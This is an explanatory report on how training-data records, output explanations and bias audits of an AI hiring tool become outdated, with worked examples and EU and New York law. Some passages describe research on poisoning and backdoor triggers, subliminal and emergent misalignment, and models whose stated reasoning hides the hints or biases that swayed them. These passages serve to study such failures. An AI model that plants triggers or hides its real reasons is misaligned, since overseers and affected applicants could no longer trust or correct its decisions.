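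These grades need careful reading because Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights themselves and counted optional fields as mandatory. They did this to reward providers who volunteer more, so a document could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. A provider may also get a high grade because it had less to report. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness partly because it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little detail. The missing domains and dataset versions are stronger evidence of a problem than a C+, because anyone can check them against the template.

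### Questions that a record can settle

A complete record is good evidence of whether a developer used personal data, obtained licences, sought consent or collected enough examples from a given group. These facts don't change when somebody later edits a prompt. Shen and colleagues worked out the least disclosure needed to establish each of them, and found that current rules often require less. The table applies their approach to the hiring tool and its language model and adds a question about behaviour.

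| Question | What would settle it | What the current rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use personal data? | A description of the data and how the developer collected them | A general answer in California; in the EU summary, an account of user data and sources |
| Did the model train on one person's work or name? | A way to query whether an item is in the training data | No duty; the Commission recommends answering rights holders' requests about web domains |
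| Did the developer have a licence or consent? | Licences, contracts and consent records | Usually whether licences exist, without their terms; data protection law covers consent |
| Do the data resemble the people who apply? | A large random sample, or the full data | No public access; authorities can inspect the hiring tool's own datasets |
| Does the tool rank men and women alike? | Tests of the tool | Nothing in a training-data record |

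Training-data records are also hard to verify. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, so outsiders cannot confirm a developer's list by questioning the model. Questioning it would not reveal whether somebody gave consent, either. An authority that doubts a record needs the data or a witness, such as a data vendor who knows that the published account is false.

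Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, so a record showing that the training data were balanced does not establish that the model will behave fairly. A developer can compensate for having few examples from a small group by giving them extra weight, and later training choices can bias a model even when its dataset is balanced. Two models with identical training-data records may therefore rank the same applicants differently, even if neither has changed since deployment.

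### From data to behaviour in a frozen model

Three lines of experiments show how far a model's behaviour can depart from what someone reading its training data would expect. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported one of them in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

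In another version, the researchers used a teacher model that they had made hostile and deceptive. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, before training the student. The student still gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none. A training-data record would correctly describe both datasets as machine-generated lists of numbers.

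The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different model families, because it depends on the two starting from the same or very similar weights. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found later in 2025 that rewording the prompts in the data was usually enough to suppress it. But Andrew Draganov and colleagues described a more robust variant in *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which worked on several models, including GPT-4.1, even after another model had paraphrased every sample. If a shared origin matters this much, the name of the model that generated the synthetic data may be one of the more informative fields in the EU template. Anthropic's summary gives only broad types of model, such as large language models.

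In emergent misalignment, the training data are visibly bad, but only in a narrow way. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave humans.

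In one control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' requests so that each user asked for it to teach a security class. The broad misalignment disappeared. A record that listed "programming examples with security flaws" would describe both datasets, though only the original produced a broadly misaligned model.

Other teams have reproduced the finding with bad medical and financial advice, and in much smaller models. Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that the most affected model gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases. However, the rate varies greatly, and OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. Anna Soligo and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the original result. Those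 experts had a fair description of the data, which is all that a reader of a training-data record has.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues tested how many documents this takes by training models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when given the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not reliably enough. Many people had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

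For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attacker placed them on ordinary web pages, they could enter a model through Common Crawl, and the public summary would still be accurate in listing Common Crawl as a source. The study is limited because its models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and an attacker still has to get the pages into the data. Draganov and colleagues' variant is also a poisoning attack, and they concluded that checks on the data alone could not stop it.

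In all these experiments, the data caused the behaviour, but the researchers could not have predicted the effect from a description of the sources. The effect depended on statistical traces, on the purpose behind an example or on a tiny fraction of the documents, and such a description leaves all of these out. Cruder inferences from a record are safer. For example, a model trained on hardly any Polish will probably rank Polish applications badly, so a provider that learns from a summary how little Polish was in the data has good reason to test for this.

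### Six months with the hiring tool

Suppose the tool goes on sale in March with complete and accurate records for the language model and the past applications the provider used to adapt it. In April the provider adds an instruction to the standing prompt to favour recent experience, which counts against people returning from parental leave. In May an employer uploads a new recruitment policy, which the tool retrieves before every ranking. By June the tool has saved 300 notes on candidates whom recruiters advanced, and many of those candidates are from the same two universities.

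In July, the outside database that the tool consults for qualifications reclassifies a foreign certificate. In August, the provider starts using recruiters' thumbs-up clicks to decide which saved notes the tool retrieves first. By September, applicants have worked out which phrases rank well and begun copying them.

Someone who submitted the same CV in March and September might have ranked tenth the first time and fortieth the second. The training-data records would be identical on both dates, and none of the six influences would appear in them.

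The provider's duties regarding the clicks depend on how it used them. If it had retrained the model on them, they would have been training data, and the provider would have had to document their origin and examine them for bias once Article 10 applies to hiring tools. Because the provider used them to reorder the tool's memory instead, they fall outside those duties, although they may have favoured the same two universities just as strongly.

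The European Commission draws a similar line for the public summary. In its notice, it excludes data that a model receives during operation, such as retrieved documents, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". In a footnote, it acknowledges that such data may significantly influence the outputs and invites providers to describe them voluntarily. The Commission does not specify whether a system that saves notes and consults them later is actively learning. Since the legal duty concerns "training", the exception most naturally covers changes to the weights, and agent memory would then remain excluded from the summary.

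There is a reasonable case for leaving the data a model receives in use out of the public summary of its training content. A model supplier cannot publish what thousands of employers have uploaded, and much of it is confidential. The summary also exists mainly to help people enforce rights over training content, and a recruiter's notes are irrelevant to that. But the provider and the employer can access data that the supplier cannot, so a record of data received in use would have to come from them.

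### Extending the record to data met in use

In the simplest version, the tool stores a short entry with every ranking. The entry identifies the model and prompt versions, the notes and documents the tool retrieved, any results from outside databases, and the feedback that affected the selection. For each saved note, the entry also gives its date, its author and the case that prompted it. An investigator could then see that the September ranking drew on eleven notes, nine of them about graduates of the two universities.

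The AI Act already requires part of this. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and logs for remote biometric identification must include the database against which the system checked a face or other input. The Act is less specific about what hiring tools must log. It normally requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an applicant rejected in March who complains in November may find that the entry has been deleted.

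Storage would cost little. If the tool ranks 10,000 applications a month and the full text behind each ranking is 50 kilobytes, six months of records come to 3 gigabytes. The harder problems are legal and organisational. The notes concern identifiable people, some of whom will ask for deletion, and a deleted note may have affected the rankings of hundreds of others. The provider could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the deleted note, which would show whether a copy produced later was genuine but could not restore the text. The employer, the provider and the model supplier each hold part of the evidence, and they would need contracts that let an investigator combine it.

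Even a perfect record of this kind only lists what went into the system. To learn which entries mattered, somebody has to measure their effect, because reading them may not reveal it. In Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation, the harmful change began with one refund and one high rating, and a reviewer reading those two entries among hundreds of others would probably have passed over both. A reviewer would notice a note that said "avoid older applicants", but might miss the pattern in fifty notes that each praised a candidate for energy.

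### Tracing outputs to training examples

Data attribution attempts that measurement for training data. The direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the results, which is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining. Let $L(z)$ be the model's loss on an output $z$, which is lower the more probable the model considers that output. If a developer had left out one of $n$ training examples, $z_i$, the loss on $z$ would have changed by approximately

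$$\Delta L(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i).$$

The two gradients, $\nabla L$, describe how small changes in the weights would affect the loss on the output and on the training example. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the average loss over the training examples, which determines how far the weights would move. A large positive result means the output would have been less likely without the example.

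For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues did so in 2023 for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still had to search only a selection of training texts, because computing a gradient for every text would have taken about as much compute as training the model.

Influence estimates can also be less useful than an ordinary text search, depending on the purpose. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues traced factual answers through the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters. Text search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated the fact, but the influence method was better at finding examples that affected the model's answer. A copyright holder would usually want the passages, while a safety investigator would usually want the influential examples.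 OLMoTrace, a 2025 tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses text search to find word-for-word matches within seconds, but it needs the complete training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

Attribution could still support the official records. Shen and colleagues note that investigators can use it to test whether a developer left a known dataset out of its disclosure, if they already suspect which one. It would probably help less with subliminal learning, where the trait came from thousands of number lists, each with a tiny effect. It also covers only the data used to train the weights, so if the September ranking changed because of a recruiter's notes, searching trillions of training tokens would not find the cause.

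The direct method is practical for stored notes and retrieved documents. An investigator can delete each of the eleven notes in turn, rerun the ranking and see whether the applicant moves. This takes eleven extra runs, or more if the model's answers vary from run to run. Notes can also work in combination, and testing every subset of eleven would take 2,048 runs, which is still far less computation than retraining a model. These tests require the same model version that produced the original ranking, which the supplier may have retired by the time anybody complains.

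## Explanations of outputs and why they go out of date

An investigator can explain an output by experiment, deleting a saved note and rerunning the ranking. Most explanations that applicants and recruiters receive are less direct. Some come from a separate method that divides the score among the applicant's features or searches for a small change that would have reversed the decision. Others are written by the language model itself.

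An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output in the version of the tool that produced it. Some explanations were never faithful, and others were faithful but describe a version the provider has since replaced. Better methods can make explanations more faithful, but they cannot keep them current after the provider changes the tool.

### One rejected applicant, explained three ways

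A simple scoring tool makes the methods easy to compare. It doubles an applicant's years of experience, adds their test result, and accepts anyone who scores at least 16. An applicant with three years of experience and a test result of 8 scores 14, so the tool rejects them.

Feature attribution divides a score among the features that produced it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture, gives feature $i$ the amount

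$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values, such as the average of all applicants. The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ also takes the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

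Suppose that applicants average five years of experience and a test result of 6, which gives a reference score of 16. Replacing the average experience with the applicant's lowers the score from 16 to 12 if it comes before the same change to the test result, and from 18 to 14 if it comes after. The effect is −4 in either order, so experience receives that value, and by the same method the test result receives +2. Together they account for the two-point difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. If the tool's features interacted, the order would matter, and the formula would average over the orders. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets to consider, so software usually has to estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

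An attribution also depends on the comparison group. If next month's applicants average three years of experience and 9 on the test, the same applicant's attributions become 0 for experience and −1 for the test. The test result now counts against the applicant, although neither the applicant nor the tool has changed.

A counterfactual explanation gives the easiest change that would have led to acceptance. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write it as

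$$a(x) = \arg\min_{x'} c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{L}(x') = 1,$$

where $x$ is the applicant's present features, $c$ is the effort of moving from $x$ to $x'$, and $\hat{L}(x') = 1$ means that the tool accepts $x'$. One more year of experience would bring this applicant to exactly 16. Two more points on the test would do the same, and the advice they receive depends on which the provider assumes to be easier. Here the provider tells them that one more year would suffice.

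The last kind of explanation is a language model's stated reasoning. A model might write that the applicant did well on the test but lacks experience. This resembles a prose version of the attributions, but nobody derived it from the score. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before a shorter answer, and a recruiter may see only the answer.

### The same applicant after an update

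The provider now retrains the tool. The new version gives experience and test result equal weight, adds them, and accepts applicants with a total of at least 13. Meanwhile, the applicant has followed the advice and worked for another year.

| | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 × experience + test result | experience + test result |
| Accepts at | 16 | 13 |
| Applicant with (3, 8) | 14, rejected | 11, rejected |
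| Attributions for (3, 8), against means of (5, 6) | −4 and +2 | −2 and +2 |
| Applicant after one more year, (4, 8) | 16, accepted | 12, rejected |

The tool rejects the applicant a second time. The advice was true when the provider gave it but no longer true a year later, when the applicant relied on it.

Another weakness of the updated attributions is that a recruiter who saw only the values for the applicant's original features, −2 and +2, would not learn why the applicant had failed. The values cancel out because the applicant's score of 11 is exactly average, but the update raised the threshold to two points above the average applicant's score. Attributions measure distance from the average rather than from the threshold.

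### Explanations that were never faithful

For a tool this simple, anyone can check an explanation against the formula. Nobody has such a formula for a large model. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that popular attribution methods often conflicted and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them, which they called the disagreement problem. Two conflicting explanations may both be accurate, because the methods measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near one applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. But a company that sees the results before choosing a method can pick whichever explanation is most convenient.

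In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue that explanations can help engineers discover mechanisms, improve designs and certify systems. But they warn that explanations produced after the fact can create a false sense of understanding, especially when they mimic human reasoning, and they call for tests of faithfulness and stability.

Researchers have developed such a test for stated reasoning. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These rates were low even though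 *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that reasoning models did significantly better than others at stating what had influenced them.

Later results are higher but vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave twelve models with public weights 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. A second way of scoring the same responses gave an average of 82.6%, so such figures depend partly on the scoring method.

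These results don't show that models became more faithful between the two studies. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in both, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the supplier may have updated DeepSeek-R1 since the first test. If so, version drift makes it harder to tell whether explanations are improving.

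Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9% of those that cited an expert's opinion. The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for hints that told the model it had chosen a certain answer in an earlier conversation. A hiring tool with a memory receives similar information when it retrieves a note about a past ranking or a recruiter's preference. The experiment did not test such notes, but it gives some reason to expect that a tool's stated reasons would often leave them out.

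Young also compared the intermediate reasoning with the final answer. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the answer about 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but some of it may arise because short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the answer gets a much poorer explanation than an auditor who can read the reasoning.

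Model size predicted faithfulness poorly, and even models from the same developer differed by 12 to 24 percentage points. If the provider of a hiring tool replaces its language model, it therefore has to retest the explanations as well as the rankings.

Hints are artificial, and an employer will care more about whether ordinary hiring decisions have unstated causes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used an automated system to look for such causes in seven models from 2025. One language model read a sample of job applications and proposed factors that might matter. The system then produced pairs of applications that differed in one factor and asked the tested model whether to interview each candidate. It flagged a factor if changing it shifted the decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of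 the pairs where the two decisions differed.

In hiring, all seven models had at least one such hidden factor. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points and favoured women, candidates with names associated with Black Americans and, in one model, Spanish speakers. Adding one sentence about religion to a loan application changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning described the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one case and acceptable in the other.

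These effects are small, and a third of those found across hiring, loans and university admissions have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. In many other cases the models cited the factor, so the system did not count it as hidden. Still, an effect of 4 percentage points on 10,000 applications changes about 400 decisions, and someone who read the stated reasons would probably find nothing wrong with most of those decisions.

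### Advice that a new version defeats

Even a perfectly faithful explanation can mislead someone who acts on it after the model has changed. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) were the first to study how often this happens, in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice on how to be accepted for everyone it rejected, and trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data. Then they counted how many people who had followed the advice exactly would be rejected by the second model.

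The share of earlier advice that failed after a model update ranged from 0% to 100%. On American bail records from 1978 and 1980, advice from a logistic regression model failed at least 96% of the time, while advice from gradient-boosted trees failed less than 1% of the time. The logistic regression's accuracy had risen from 94% to 95.4%, so a provider that monitored only accuracy would have counted the update as an improvement even though nearly all of the earlier advice no longer worked.

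Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper advice is more likely to fail. A method that minimises effort takes the applicant just past the threshold, where a small change in the model is enough to reject them again. If the distance past the threshold follows an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$, and an update moves the threshold by $\delta$, the share of advice that fails is

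$$Q = 1 - e^{-\rho\delta}.$$

If people who follow the advice end up one point past the threshold on average, moving the threshold by half a point makes 39% of the advice fail. In the worked example, one more year took the applicant to exactly 16, with no margin. Two more years would have given them 13 under the new version, enough for acceptance, but the original version did not require the second year.

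Newer methods build in that margin deliberately. *ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that holds across many models that fit the data almost equally well. This should help when retraining produces a model similar to the old one. It offers less protection if the provider changes the scoring rule or replaces the language model, because the new version may be very different from the models in that set.

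Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a model that screens software engineers and has learned that good candidates often have either a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some rejected applicants are advised to get the degree and others to post more code. Studying makes people better engineers, but software can generate daily posts for them. If enough applicants use it, the next model will learn that GitHub activity no longer indicates skill and will reject the people who followed the advice to post more code.

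In a test based on American college admissions data, acceptance among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% once the model was refitted to data that included them. Advice that targeted causes of success remained effective. The researchers had set the assumed effort of each change so that the standard methods would recommend a superficial one, so the 80% figure illustrates what can go wrong rather than a typical loss. They recommend that organisations give only advice that would improve the applicant's actual qualifications. This requires knowing what causes good performance, which few employers can be sure of.

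### Recruiters and update opacity

After some months of using a tool, recruiters may also learn that it undervalues career breaks, or that its top five candidates are usually sound. An update can make this knowledge wrong without anyone telling them. Joshua Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" in 2025 for cases in which experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous one on the same input.

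Research on invalidated advice examines whether a rejected person can still rely on an explanation, while update opacity concerns whether the tool's users can still rely on their own understanding of it. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), users may lack the information they need because the provider did not record it, put it where they cannot reach it in time, or wrote it in a form they cannot use. The paper argues that the AI Act leaves a gap, because many updates are lawful without a new assessment but still change how people should interpret the outputs.

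The main example is a tool that helps emergency doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, a firmware upgrade changes the images from the hospital's scanners, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the tool now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know this sends a patient for monitoring when the patient should have been transferred. The provider can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

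Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider chooses several measures of how the system works and records them at launch as a list $\mathbf{m}(t_0)$. After each update it measures them again, and it informs users if

$$\Delta\bigl(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)\bigr) > \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two lists and $\varepsilon$ is a limit stricter than the one for reassessment. For the hiring tool, suppose the measures are accuracy, 0.92 at launch, and the share of career-changers that the tool advances, 0.20. Three updates take them to 0.90 and 0.19, then 0.86 and 0.17, then 0.84 and 0.14. If the provider adds up the differences from launch, the distances are 0.03, 0.09 and 0.14, so with a limit of 0.10 the third update triggers a notice. Comparing each version only with its predecessor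 would have triggered none, because no single step exceeds 0.06.

The proposal is untested and depends heavily on the choice of measures. In the stroke example, a provider that tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded a small improvement and warned nobody. It would have had to decide to track transfer rates by age before it knew that age would matter.

Comparing explanations from the two versions is not a reliable substitute. In the worked example, an applicant with three years of experience and a test result of 8 is two points below the threshold both before and after the update. But in the explanations, experience goes from −4 to −2 while the test result stays at +2, which wrongly suggests that the update helped the applicant by two points.

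### What tests of predictions cannot certify

A provider cannot, in general, get around the fragility of explanations by certifying only the tool's decisions. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove this in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They show that two models can have identical results on every test of their predictions but differ in what drives their decisions and in how well they perform later.

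A hypothetical second scoring tool illustrates the proof. It uses the original formula but adds 8 points for a certificate that no applicant in the March test holds. Both tools give every March applicant the same score, so their accuracy, calibration and selection rates on that test are identical. In November, some applicants hold the certificate, and the second tool accepts many whom the first would reject. No analysis of the March results could have distinguished the tools, but someone who read the formulas would have noticed the extra 8 points.

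In a numerical version of the example, two models matched exactly on the test data, but in later use one kept an accuracy of 0.82 and the other's fell to 0.41. The researchers also show that the problem can arise when the hidden feature is rare in the test data, not only when it is absent. The two models' test results then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the feature becomes rarer.

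The argument assumes that the certifier can use only the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the test data, and that later inputs contain something those data lacked. The theorem proves that such pairs of models exist, but not that they are common. It does not cover monitoring the model in use, which would include November's applicants, or testing it on invented applications, if somebody thought to invent one with the certificate.

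In the proof, an "explanation" is a direct reading of how sensitive the model is to each feature, which requires access to the model itself. A language model's stated reasoning is one of its outputs, so under the paper's definitions it counts as a prediction and cannot substitute for this kind of explanation.

Experiments partly support checking a model's explanations for signs of tampering. Researchers trained a simple text classifier on messages containing a rare phrase that an attacker could later use to steer it. As they planted the phrase more often, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on matching test data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. Only the model's attributions shifted in a way that pointed to the attack, drifting from 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change. But the researchers' limit for withholding a certificate was 0.20, so the compromised model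 would still have passed.

The attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, succeeded almost every time, but neither the predictions nor the attributions revealed it, because the researchers computed both on ordinary messages without the phrase. They acknowledge this as a limit of their method. The theorem is a good argument against relying on prediction tests alone, but it does not establish that explanation tests would catch what those tests miss.

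It also creates a problem for companies that rent a model. The provider of the hiring tool cannot inspect its supplier's weights, so it cannot gather the kind of evidence the theorem requires. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits by the supplier, or access for outside evaluators under agreed terms.

### Reading the model's internals

Interpretability researchers try to find evidence of how large models produce their outputs by studying the models' weights and internal activity. If they could fully describe a model's mechanisms, they could compare two versions directly and check any stated reason for an output against what the model had computed.

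Explaining neural networks completely has proven difficult and now looks like a distant goal. In a December 2026 statement of its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that it is moving away from that goal and towards safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving more tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

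The supplier of the hiring tool's model may therefore be able to detect some kinds of internal activity that the stated reasoning leaves out, but this would not give a rejected applicant a complete and verified account of the decision. The supplier would also need to check that its monitors still worked after each change to the weights, because validating a method on one set of weights does not show that it works on another.

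### Which version the law asks about

European law gives people a right to useful explanations but doesn't require a complete account of the model. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The related Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it.

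In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The explanation of such a decision must enable the person to understand and challenge it, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* states that a company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or authority can examine the material in closed proceedings. The Court also indicated that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

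The AI Act adds two duties. Article 13, which like Article 10 does not yet apply to hiring tools, requires providers to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's outputs. The provider's instructions must also describe any changes it had planned at the first assessment. Article 86 gives affected people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, in the wording reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The right covers most listed high-risk uses, including hiring, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply when a recruiter makes the final choice. It applies only where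 EU law does not already provide the right, according to the text from DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

Neither Article 15 nor Article 86 mentions versions, but their purpose suggests that an explanation should describe the version that made the decision. Article 86 refers to the decision taken, and the Court's judgment concerned the procedure actually applied to the customer's data. Suppose the original tool rejected the applicant in March, and the employer answers their request in November by running an explanation method on the updated tool. The method would report −2 for experience, which is correct for the updated tool, but the figure for the version that rejected the applicant was −4.

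A job applicant who contests a rejection wants to know why it happened, and later updates to the system cannot change the reason. An explanation of a decision made in March is therefore still valid in November. To provide one, the employer needs only access to the version that made the decision and the data it used. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, likewise stresses that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

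An employer can explain a contested past decision if it keeps the version of the system that made it, but that can be a lot to keep. The simple scoring tool requires only two formulas, while the real hiring tool requires the language model, the prompt, the retrieved notes and any random settings, and the supplier may have retired the model. Storing an explanation with every decision is easy, but the employer could not then answer a new question, such as whether one more year of experience would have changed the result. A court could not test a stored explanation it doubted, and an explanation that was unfaithful in March would remain so in the record.

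A stored version also cannot help someone who wants to know what to do next. The employer could tell applicants how long its advice will hold, or promise to honour it for a fixed period by scoring returning applicants with both the old version and the new one. With that promise, the applicant in the worked example who returned with four years of experience would be accepted. The employer would have to accept some people whom the newer tool rates as unsuitable, and neither Article 15 nor Article 86 requires it to make this promise.

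## Bias audits and how long their results last

The employer would need a bias audit to find out whether the new version treats men and women differently, because scoring returning applicants with both versions would not show this. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

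### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies auditors that helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible for ensuring that one took place.

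The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's decisions about real applicants. The records can come from several employers, but an employer may rely on the audit only if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city sets no standard for test data, but the published summary must include the source of the test data. The auditor may not infer applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names or other clues.

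The auditor uses these data to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, but may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median of the whole sample and divides it by the highest group's share. This method can miss differences between groups near the top of a ranking. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.54.

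Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It must also give the number of applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown and the date it began using the tool.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and NYC DCWP states that it requires no specific action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. In one of the agency's worked examples, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 for "culture fit" because only three of the 12 scored above the median. An employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool without breaching the law, but a rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a discrimination claim.

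### The hiring tool after a model swap

Suppose an audit of the hiring tool in early March finds that it advances 40% of men and 34% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.34/0.40 = 0.85, above the customary four-fifths threshold of 0.8. In early November, the provider replaces the language model, and the tool now advances 42% of men and 31% of women. The ratio falls to 0.74, but the employer's website still shows 0.85.

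The employer may rely on the March audit until the following March, because under the rule an audit is valid for a year. The rule's provisions on audits do not mention versions or updates. A claimant might argue that the tool with its new model is a different, unaudited tool, but the rule defines a tool by what it does and doesn't address this argument.

The employer could easily miss the change. If equal numbers of men and women apply, the overall share of applicants who advance falls only from 37% to 36.5%. The next audit could also miss the change. Suppose the auditor pools a year of historical data, with the same number of applications each month. Eight months come from the old model and four from the new one.

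| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March audit | 40% | 34% | 0.85 |
| New model, from November | 42% | 31% | 0.74 |
| Next audit, pooling March to February | 40.7% | 33% | 0.81 |

The pooled ratio is above the threshold, although the current model's ratio has been below it for four months. The auditor could avoid this by using only the data from November onwards, which the city allows if the summary explains the choice. But no rule requires this, and a vendor that commissions the audit has little reason to ask for it.

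### Compliance and enforcement

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. It is hard to know how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh a score alongside other evidence can decide that the law does not apply. From outside, this employer looks the same as one that is ignoring the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

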